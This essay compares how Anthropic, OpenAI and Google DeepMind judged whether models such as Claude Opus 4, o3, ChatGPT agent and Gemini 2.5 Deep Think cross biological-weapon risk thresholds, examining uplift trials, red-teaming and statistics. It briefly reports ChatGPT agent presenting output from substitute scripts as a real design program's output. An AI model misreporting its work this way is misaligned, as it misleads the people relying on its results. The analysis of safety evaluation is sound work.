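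Most of the differences between CBRN-3 and Google DeepMind's level make CBRN-3 easier for a model to reach, because the attacker in Anthropic's definition has money and need not cause mass casualties. But if Anthropic's baseline includes the chatbots of 2023, that makes CBRN-3 harder to reach, because a model's help is then measured against theirs.

### Whether the wording is too loose to matter

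One could object that this analysis reads too much into a few short sentences, because a company's interpretation of "significant" can move its threshold further than any choice of baseline year would.

*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the two companies' frameworks as differing only "slightly" and treats High and CBRN-3 as a single threshold, defined as substantial help to novices in creating or obtaining dangerous weapons. That summary leaves out the baselines and deployment. The post forecasts when models would reach the threshold, with a median estimate of late 2025. The omissions do little harm to a rough forecast, but they matter more to someone who wants to know whether two particular models can do the same things.

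The invented example partly supports the reply. Moving the baseline from 2023 to 2021 multiplies the measured uplift by about 1.7. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic regarded uplift of up to 2.8-fold as acceptable and 5-fold or more as a significant additional risk. The second figure is about 1.8 times the first, so the range Anthropic left to judgment was slightly wider than the whole effect of changing the baseline. The two baselines give opposite results only if the mark lies between 2.4-fold and 4-fold. The model exceeds a 2-fold mark on both baselines and a 5-fold mark on neither.

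But a company that runs a trial has to decide what result would worry it, and once it has chosen a number, the other clauses can still change whether a model crosses the threshold. Gupta and colleagues show this with one model and one set of plans. They defined "material uplift" in advance and required the model to provide it both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve a plan of their own. The model met both conditions only for radiological plans. They also tested another clause in Amazon's threshold, on whether the model gave expert-level instruction, and the model met it for all four types of weapon. Experts gave that rating in 19% of cases for biology and 69% for chemistry, above the 10% required. If Amazon's threshold had consisted of that clause alone, the model would have crossed it in biology, where the team found the least uplift.

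The study is limited evidence about the other three companies. It tested Amazon's wording, nobody carried out the plans, and the team set some of its marks after discussion with experts, so the numbers still relied on judgment. It does show that even when the loose words have a fixed meaning, the result can depend on which clause is chosen.

Loose wording is also a poor reason to treat the thresholds as equivalent. If "significant" can mean 2-fold uplift at one company and 5-fold at another, two thresholds with identical wording could mark different capabilities.

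## The evidence behind Anthropic's ASL-3 verdict on Claude Opus 4

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic published more about its biological testing than any other developer. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) counts ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. One of Anthropic's was an uplift trial, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model. The Future of Life Institute surveyed seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models, but neither had published one for a current model.

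### The planning trial

Anthropic recruited outsiders through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed acquisition plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed, but had no guidance on using them. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

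The control group scored an average of 25% ± 13, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11 and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13. Anthropic divided the assisted scores by the control score and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less and significantly higher at 5 or more. It also counted a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8 as significant.

Opus 4's result was therefore in the acceptable range, below the lower mark of 2.8. Anthropic still judged it too close to that mark to rule out the need for ASL-3, but concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. Anthropic evidently wanted some margin below 2.8 but did not specify how much.

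Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with access to the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. A high-scoring plan can still fail. In the previous round of the trial, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, one participant scored 91%, but Anthropic reported that even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

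The rubric gives partial credit, so the Opus 4 group's 63% score doesn't measure its chance of success. If only plans without critical errors had counted, every group would have scored zero, leaving no ratio to report. The trial is better evidence that Opus 4 gives "significant" assistance, which CBRN-3 requires, than that people using it could succeed. The trial also covered only the acquisition of a weapon, so it is incomplete evidence if CBRN-3 requires help with deployment as well.

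### How precise the uplift figure is

Anthropic did not define the ± in its results. If it represents the uncertainty in each average, the control group's true average could be between 12% and 38%, and the Opus 4 group's between 50% and 76%. The ratio could then be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's marks.

That range is too wide, because it assumes both averages were off by the full amount in opposite directions. The ± may also describe something else, such as the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). In the earlier round, the participant who scored 91% belonged to a group that averaged 57% ± 20, so the band does not cover everyone's score. If 20 is the standard deviation, that participant scored 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which would be unremarkable for the best person in a small group.

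A third candidate, the standard error, is a common measure of how far an average might be off, but it is unlikely here. In a group of nine, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39 points. With an average of 25%, a spread that wide would require nearly every plan to score close to 0% or 100%. The most likely meanings are therefore the standard deviation and the 95% margin of error on the average.

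The table gives the 95% range for each uplift figure under both readings, assuming nine people per group and scores that follow a roughly bell-shaped curve.

| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 uplift | Sonnet 4 uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 4.0 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 95% margin of error on the average | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 3.3 |

Opus 4 helped under either reading of the ±, but the trial was too small to establish whether its uplift was above or below 2.8. That supports Anthropic's decision not to rule out the CBRN-3 threshold for Opus 4. The case for ruling it out for Sonnet 4 is weaker. If the ± is a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's range ends just below 2.8, or just reaches it with groups of eight. If the ± is a margin of error, the range extends well past 2.8, and the trial could not rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 either.

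The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's average score, which is the denominator for both models. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly 2.8. In the earlier round, two control groups differed by slightly more than 2.5 points, with participants from Sepal averaging 24% and Anthropic employees 27%.

The uplift figure also depends on the grading rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Anthropic still kept its thresholds at 2.8 and 5. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old one would have given about 3.5, which is above the lower threshold. The proportion may have been different for Opus 4, since a change of rubric can affect good and bad plans differently.

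### An upper mark that was probably out of reach

With the controls at 25%, a perfect score would be only a four-fold uplift, and five-fold would require an average score of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out this problem in June 2025, and noted that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores. Five-fold uplift would be possible if scores could exceed 100%. However, 100% appears to have been the maximum, because Anthropic reported all its scores as percentages and had chosen an average of 80% in the earlier round as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities.

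The alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8, has the same difficulty. The natural reading is the assisted score minus the control score, which for a perfect score is 0.75. Ho and Berg suggest another formula, in which the gain is divided by the assisted score:

- for Opus 4, (63 − 25) ÷ 63 = 0.60;
- for a perfect score, (100 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.75.

This would explain why Anthropic paired the two numbers, because a raw uplift of 0.8 on this formula always equals a 5-fold uplift. But against these controls, even a perfect score would fall short of that. Perhaps the 0.8 is the earlier round's 80% average under a new name. A group could reach an 80% average, but against the same controls that would be only a 3.2-fold uplift.

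The marks of 2.8 and 5 seem to have come from a different kind of study. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it had derived them from its threat analysis for a "real-world" uplift trial. Few unassisted novices would succeed in such a trial. If 2% succeeded without a model and 10% with one, the uplift would be 5-fold, and it could go much higher. A written test with partial credit starts from a much higher baseline, so scores have less room to multiply.

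Anthropic described using the same marks for a written trial as conservative, since writing a plan does not require hands-on skill, materials or persistence. This is reasonable, because uplift on paper may shrink in a laboratory. But the high baseline holds the ratio down. With a baseline of 25%, a group has to average more than 70% to exceed even the lower mark, so it isn't clear that the marks were strict overall.

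If the maximum score was 100%, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but the 5-fold mark could not show that a model had crossed CBRN-3. In that case, Anthropic's precautionary verdict on Opus 4 was the most serious conclusion this part of the trial could support.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It had little laboratory evidence. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on know-how might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

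A much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), came out nine months after the verdict. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, without safety classifiers.

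Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated about a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

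The top of that range is just below 2.8, and this trial was physical, so it was closer to the kind for which Anthropic had devised the 2.8 threshold. The result suggests that the planning trial may have overstated how much mid-2025 models would help a novice in the laboratory. It does not establish that Opus 4 was below CBRN-3, because participants could choose among several companies' models, received a stocked laboratory, and did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. Hong and colleagues also warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because the same models might provide more help to more skilled users or with better tools.

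### The other biological tests

The table sets out the main results that Anthropic had in May 2025, with the mark it had chosen for each test.

| Test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
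| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| Weapons knowledge | 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Near human level on three |

In the virology tasks, Opus 4 worked as an agent, using software tools to complete many steps in sequence without a person's help. Each task had a design part and a laboratory-protocol part. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on the first task and between the two marks on the second. Anthropic wrote that these scores increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

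The scores may overstate the model's ability, because Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on the first task and any success in five on the second. A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would not know which attempt to use. Anthropic made the same argument about a creative biology test, where it used the average score because an attacker could not check which answers were right.

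Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August with Claude Opus 4.1, gives separate scores for the two parts. Opus 4 scored 0.98 for design and 0.85 for protocols on the first task, and 0.91 and 0.79 on the second. On both tasks the overall score is close to the product of the two scores, as expected if success requires both parts. Opus 4 was weaker on protocols, and most of its improvement over Sonnet 3.7 was in design.

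Deloitte's biosecurity staff red-teamed the models for three days, questioning them as an attacker might. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic, some of its outside testers found Opus 4 "qualitatively" different from any model they had tested before. This evidence seems to have influenced the verdict considerably, although it is the hardest for an outsider to check, because the experts had no set threshold to judge the models against and Anthropic did not publish their report.

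The results on the knowledge questions were evidence against the ASL-3 verdict. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions, well short of the 27 Anthropic required. It did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which scored 18. Anthropic gave the test little weight because the human grading was unreliable. Sonnet 3.7's score had been 17 in the earlier report.

Two other tests had little influence on the verdict. No model could design DNA that both worked and got past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. A multiple-choice virology test could no longer distinguish the models as Anthropic needed, because even Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded the human baseline.

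The tests that counted most were not independent of one another. Deloitte graded the planning trial, carried out the red-teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its staff misjudged which steps are hardest for a novice, the mistake could have affected all four.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the Claude 4 report with a checklist for reporting such tests. They credited Anthropic with publishing a mark for each test. But Anthropic did not state which combination of results would have changed the verdict, and outsiders have found it difficult to judge how the results fit together. It also gave no sample from the 33 knowledge questions, so readers cannot tell whether the questions required planning or only recall of facts. The review did not cover the planning trial.

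Although the verdict concerned CBRN weapons in general, the published evidence is almost entirely about biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for the other two, and it did not publish the nuclear and radiological results.

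### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. That level concerns substantial help to state programmes with moderate resources, for instance in designing new weapons, and on relevant tests Opus 4 was barely better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. It scored 0.45 ± 0.08 on the creative biology questions, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Sonnet 3.7. All the Claude models fell below the rule-out threshold on four of six computing tasks related to pathogens. An expert who spent two days probing Opus 4 for help with novel weapons found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

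These tests also had weaknesses. Anthropic treated the creative questions as weak evidence because it had no human baseline and did not know what score should worry it. In some of the computing tasks, the models could find answers in the published literature instead of working them out. Still, the results fit a model that had become more useful to novices without becoming much more useful to experts.

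### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The planning trial and the red-teaming separated the two models most clearly. The knowledge questions did not separate them, and on the second virology task they were less than nine points apart. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in marks, where Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation, yet Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in mark.

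Anthropic's policy required a case that a model in that position was safely below the threshold. Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already cleared. Sonnet 3.7 had also scored in the middle zone on the virology task, with 69.7% on an earlier version of the test.

The comparison with Opus 4 is also weaker because the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic thought this version was probably less capable than the one it released, so the released model's uplift may be higher than 1.70. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the verdict. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers usually fail to explain why strong results on biological tests indicate safety. That criticism applies better to Anthropic's decision to clear Sonnet 4 than to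 its decision to take precautions with Opus 4, since only Sonnet 4 needed an argument that it was safe to release at ASL-2.

Ho and Berg reached a similar view of Opus 4. They thought the published tests made it plausible that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence for it. They considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3.

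### A decision made before the results

When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3. After that launch, and before it had results for Opus 4, it decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them working before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them.

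Anthropic's plan would have put Opus 4 under ASL-3, at least at first, even if it had scored the same as Sonnet 4. The part of the verdict that depended on testing was therefore Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out CBRN-3.

Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could also release Opus 4 without finishing its assessment, which it said takes longer as a model approaches a threshold. It kept ASL-3 for Opus 4.1 in August, again as a precaution. Its policy did not require a full assessment of such a small upgrade, so it ran only automated tests, with no new trial with people.

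## The evidence behind OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological verdicts

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4's results with thresholds it had set beforehand, though it did not always follow them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied more on the overall judgment of the people who reviewed the tests. OpenAI cleared o3 and then, within months, declined to clear ChatGPT agent, a closely related model. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Comparing the evidence within each pair is the best available way to find out why each company's verdict changed.

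### Four tests that did not separate o3 from ChatGPT agent

Before releasing o3 in April 2025, OpenAI gave it four sets of biology questions:

- long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat, which another OpenAI model graded against a rubric;
- 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio;
- 108 open-ended questions that each describe a faulty laboratory protocol and its result, and ask how to fix it;
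- multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind people usually pick up only by doing the work or knowing others who do it.

OpenAI also gave the protocol questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. On the tacit-knowledge questions, the consensus score among experts was 80%, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

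In July, OpenAI ran the same four tests on ChatGPT agent. Three of them have human scores for comparison.

| Test | Human score | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Above |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 42% (median expert) | 43% in April; below 42% after a correction | Below |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 54% (expert consensus) | Below | Below |
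| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | Below | Below |

None of these five human scores, used as the threshold for High, would have produced both of OpenAI's verdicts. Both o3 and ChatGPT agent scored above the virology average and the 63% tacit-knowledge score, but below the two consensus scores. On the protocol questions, a helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored just above the human median in April, while ChatGPT agent scored below it in July.

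OpenAI lowered o3's 43% score on the protocol questions after doing more to remove contamination, which occurs when a model can look up an answer instead of working it out. With that correction, ChatGPT agent had the highest score of any model on those questions. It did no better than earlier models in virology, and o3 still led on tacit knowledge in August. Both models scored above 20% on every stage of the long-form test, but OpenAI had warned in April that this test was close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

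### What OpenAI learned from further testing

OpenAI listed three biology exercises for ChatGPT agent that it had not listed for o3. In one, experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, tried to use the model to design new threats. They found that the model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant uplift in designing a novel and feasible threat. That result concerns OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, and provides little evidence about High.

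SecureBio's comparison was more informative. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and found that it performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent failed as well. On small samples from two other tests, it did worse than o3, apparently because the product had changed during testing. It was now answering after about 15 seconds, without its usual long series of searches.

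The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of rare expertise. SecureBio selected ten questions that depend on a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, and o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would have had at most about a 5% chance of getting four or more right, so the difference is probably real. Its size is less certain, because SecureBio deliberately chose questions that o3 typically got wrong. o3 scored 44% on the whole test in August.

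SecureBio concluded that this skill at research gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to a malicious actor. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours testing the agent and found that it could handle several connected requests in one conversation and cite obscure publications more accurately than earlier models. It was less reliable with specialist software. When it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's own, a failure SecureBio had also observed in o3.

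For the last exercise, OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but it was weaker at carrying out tasks with tools.

The experts expected the model to give the most uplift to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and critical judgment, because the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Both kinds of user fit OpenAI's definition of a novice. The comments therefore suggest that the model was near or above High for the graduate student and below it for the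 undergraduate. OpenAI has not specified which of them its threshold refers to.

ChatGPT agent's main advantage was finding information, and OpenAI's four standard tests were poorly suited to measuring that. When a test is meant to measure reasoning, OpenAI treats an answer found online as contamination. But a novice benefits from a correct answer however the model got it. The seven experts thought the agent might do days of research in minutes. That speed could be real uplift over the tools of 2021, even if every document the agent found was already online then.

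OpenAI's description of High also changed between documents. Its framework refers only to helping novices create known threats. The system card for ChatGPT agent describes the "threshold of record" as helping novices to "acquire or create and deploy" such threats, which is close to the version of CBRN-3 in Anthropic's main table. If OpenAI judged the agent against this wording, then High required help with deployment, and the two companies' thresholds were more alike than their policies suggest.

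### A trial with novices, but with the safeguards on

OpenAI also measured how much ChatGPT agent helped novices, though it did so to test the product's safeguards. It recruited contractors with backgrounds in scientific and technical fields other than biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with those resources plus ChatGPT agent.

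On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had decided in advance to look for a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It found no evidence of an effect that large, and the statistics suggest the agent's effect was smaller.

This result doesn't show whether the model had reached High, because High refers to what a model can do before safeguards. The agent may have been of little use to these contractors, or the safeguards may have blocked the answers that would have helped. Testing a third group with the helpful-only version could have shown which explanation was right. Anthropic's planning trial used models without safeguards, so its uplift figures are not comparable with these scores. The contractors also had no background in biology, so they probably knew less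 than the novice described in OpenAI's threshold.

### The argument from small gains

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent was only an incremental improvement. It argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold.

OpenAI had been preparing for such a verdict for months. When it judged o3 to be below High, it reported that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the risk limited because experts already know so much. It also repeated an earlier system card's warning that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help, and said it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, predicted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*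 (2025) that some of o3's successors would reach High.

The argument addresses a real weakness in testing. Suppose a developer releases five models in a row, each 3 points better than the last, and its test can't reliably detect a difference of less than 5 points. The developer could miss every improvement, although the fifth model would be 12 points ahead of the first. It can avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed score or with the same older model. Under its policy, Anthropic does this to some extent, since it measures progress from the last model it examined in full.

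OpenAI's version has no fixed reference point, so it explains why the verdict had to change eventually but not why it changed in July. The same reasoning would have supported a High verdict for o3, which also came after a model that OpenAI had described as on the cusp. Extended far enough, it would support a High verdict for every earlier model.

One such reason is the agent's skill at combining sources, which SecureBio had found to be new. Another possible reason is that the safeguards were ready. OpenAI was still increasing its investment in them in April, and by July it had a two-stage monitor that checked all of ChatGPT agent's traffic for dangerous biological content. OpenAI did not cite the safeguards' readiness as a reason for the verdict, and the timing is only weak evidence that it was.

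Two OpenAI employees defended the decision when the product came out. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a LessWrong article, reproduces their posts. Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although OpenAI could not be sure that the model would enable a novice. Keren Gu explained that High applies to a model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The article also supports OpenAI, arguing that a company should add safeguards when it might need them, because waiting for proof would mean acting too late.

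That is a good argument for the safeguards, but outsiders can't use it to place the model on a scale. Barak also went further than the system card, writing that it was "definitely not true" any longer that models only provide information people could find by searching. OpenAI's published evidence for this came from experts' impressions and tests of the model alone, and included no trial in which novices used the model without its safeguards.

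Later results support the premise that small gains add up. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 42% in 2025. SecureBio later reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a more recent OpenAI model beat all previously tested models on three of four knowledge tests.

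### What the GPT-5 card added

When OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in August, the gain over o3 was even harder to find. SecureBio ran each model ten times on its tests, with these average scores:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | – |
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% |
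| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% |

The ordinary version of GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on two of the five rows and lower on three. SecureBio also compared the helpful-only versions on four longer tasks, and GPT-5 was slightly weaker on two, slightly stronger on one and almost identical on the other. After probing both helpful-only models by hand, SecureBio judged them broadly similar.

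Both helpful-only versions scored more than ten points below their ordinary counterparts on the pathogen test, and the ordinary versions rarely refused to answer. The extra training that removes refusals may also remove some ability. If so, a company that relies on helpful-only models to find the upper limit of a model's capability may underestimate that limit.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates, which might be more capable. This decision was largely a precaution about future versions and was not based on an improvement. In its verdict on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had at least referred to a gain that testers could observe.

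OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench, a test with a published threshold. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used and that were not available online, and wrote three questions about each, introducing realistic mistakes. OpenAI gave the test to 12 other experts and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold.

GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3 on the new test. The mark could have separated the two models only if it fell between their scores, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. The new test makes OpenAI's evidence easier to follow, but it does not explain why OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and not o3.

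### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the alert threshold

According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical capability levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result was therefore also a forecast that the company's next models were unlikely to reach the CBRN level before the next regular round of testing.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used two kinds of internal test. One was a group of public multiple-choice question sets in biology and chemistry, including an earlier version of SecureBio's virology test. The company ran each set 100 times with the answers in a different order and reported the average. It regards the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is reassuring but a high score doesn't show whether a model could help cause such harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro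 scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on every set.

In the other test, specialists wrote open-ended questions about single steps of an attack and judged the answers for accuracy, completeness and practical use. The questions covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company left chemical weapons to outside testers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave detailed and accurate answers, some of them potentially actionable, but it did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the difficult steps on which an attack depends.

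Google DeepMind gave this as the reason that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL. It added that the model offered only incremental uplift over an ordinary search, mainly by bringing scattered procedures together, and that users could already get much of the same material from Gemini 2.0. The company did not separately explain why the model was below the lower alert threshold, so a reader can't tell how close it came to that threshold.

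### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind gave it a full set of tests because it differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google DeepMind found that Deep Think beat all the earlier models on the multiple-choice questions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Its open-ended answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google DeepMind still concluded from the open-ended test, in almost the same words it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model did not consistently or completely get users through all the key bottlenecks. That finding had been enough to rule out the CCL for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not enough for Deep Think.

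The main change was an additional exercise. Eight internal and seven external experts red-teamed the model on a few scenarios, looking at everything a low-resourced attacker would need to do. The company chose the scenarios after seeing early signs of concern in its regular tests. It then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time the model would save.

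The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Google DeepMind named the experts' assessment, together with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for its verdict. It did not publish the estimates or how much they varied between experts, and it withheld the scenarios in order to prevent misuse.

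Uplift on some steps of an attack may or may not greatly increase the overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an unassisted person has a 50% chance at each of three and a 2% chance at the last, for an overall chance of 0.25%. A model that raises the three easier steps to 90% but doesn't help with the hard one increases the overall chance to about 1.5%. That is nearly a six-fold uplift, but the attacker still almost always fails. Whether it counts as a "substantial increase in ability" again depends on whether one uses the ratio of the two figures or the difference between them.

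Outside groups were testing the model at the same time. In their interim results, Deep Think planned better than its predecessors and sometimes gave specific, actionable help, but it occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice. Those errors limit its value to an attacker with little training. They matter less for a skilled attacker with little money, whom Google DeepMind's threshold could also cover.

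### What "alert threshold reached, more evaluation needed" means

Google DeepMind's verdict went further than an alert, because the company also could not yet say whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind still concluded that it was below the CCL.

OpenAI, by contrast, decided how to treat ChatGPT agent without establishing what it could do, and its verdict did not call for a further study of whether the model was really above High. Google DeepMind explicitly left open whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, and later decided that it had not. By then, the company's earlier forecast from Gemini 2.5 Pro had also proved right, although it couldn't confirm that when it released Deep Think.

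It is also unclear which weapons Google DeepMind's alert was about. The company wrote that the model had enough technical knowledge in "certain CBRN scenarios and stages", so the alert could have come from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear scenario. Most comparisons assume it was a verdict on biology. Biology must have been central to OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI uses biological tests to decide the verdict for its whole biological and chemical category.

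Both companies tested the model they warned about more extensively than the one they had cleared. OpenAI listed seven biological evaluations for ChatGPT agent and four for o3, and Google DeepMind added expert red-teaming for Deep Think. Google DeepMind also said its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at identifying significant uplift. Part of the difference between the verdicts may therefore come from the testing. Fifteen experts might also have found substantial uplift in Gemini 2.5 Pro if they had spent as much effort on it.

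### Judgment or marks set in advance

Both companies based their biological verdicts on an overall view of the evidence, and neither named a published score that had decided its verdict. They do use numerical criteria elsewhere. Google DeepMind's alert threshold for automated AI research is an average score on a set of programming tasks, which it set above human performance because it expected such short tasks to be unusually easy for AI. OpenAI chose an effect size before its trial with novices.

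OpenAI's tests show why a company might not want to be bound by a test score. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average of 40% on the virology questions, so a threshold at that level would have flagged it. If OpenAI had set a threshold at the experts' median on the protocol questions, o3 would have crossed it in April and dropped back below it in July, when OpenAI corrected the score. For GPT-5, SecureBio replaced the virology test with a harder version, on which the median expert scored only 22.1%, so any threshold based on the old version would have been useless.

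A test can also measure the wrong thing or have a poorly chosen mark. None of OpenAI's four standard tests would have detected ChatGPT agent's skill at combining sources, which experts noticed within a few hours. Anthropic's upper mark for its planning trial was probably higher than any score its participants could reach.

Because OpenAI relied on judgment, outsiders can't tell where the line was. Its framework lets its Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below High if the model's automated test results did not cross OpenAI's indicative thresholds. o3 scored higher than several groups of human experts. The thresholds may have been higher still, or the group may have decided that crossing them did not matter. OpenAI's published account is consistent with either explanation, and also with the group becoming more cautious between April and July.

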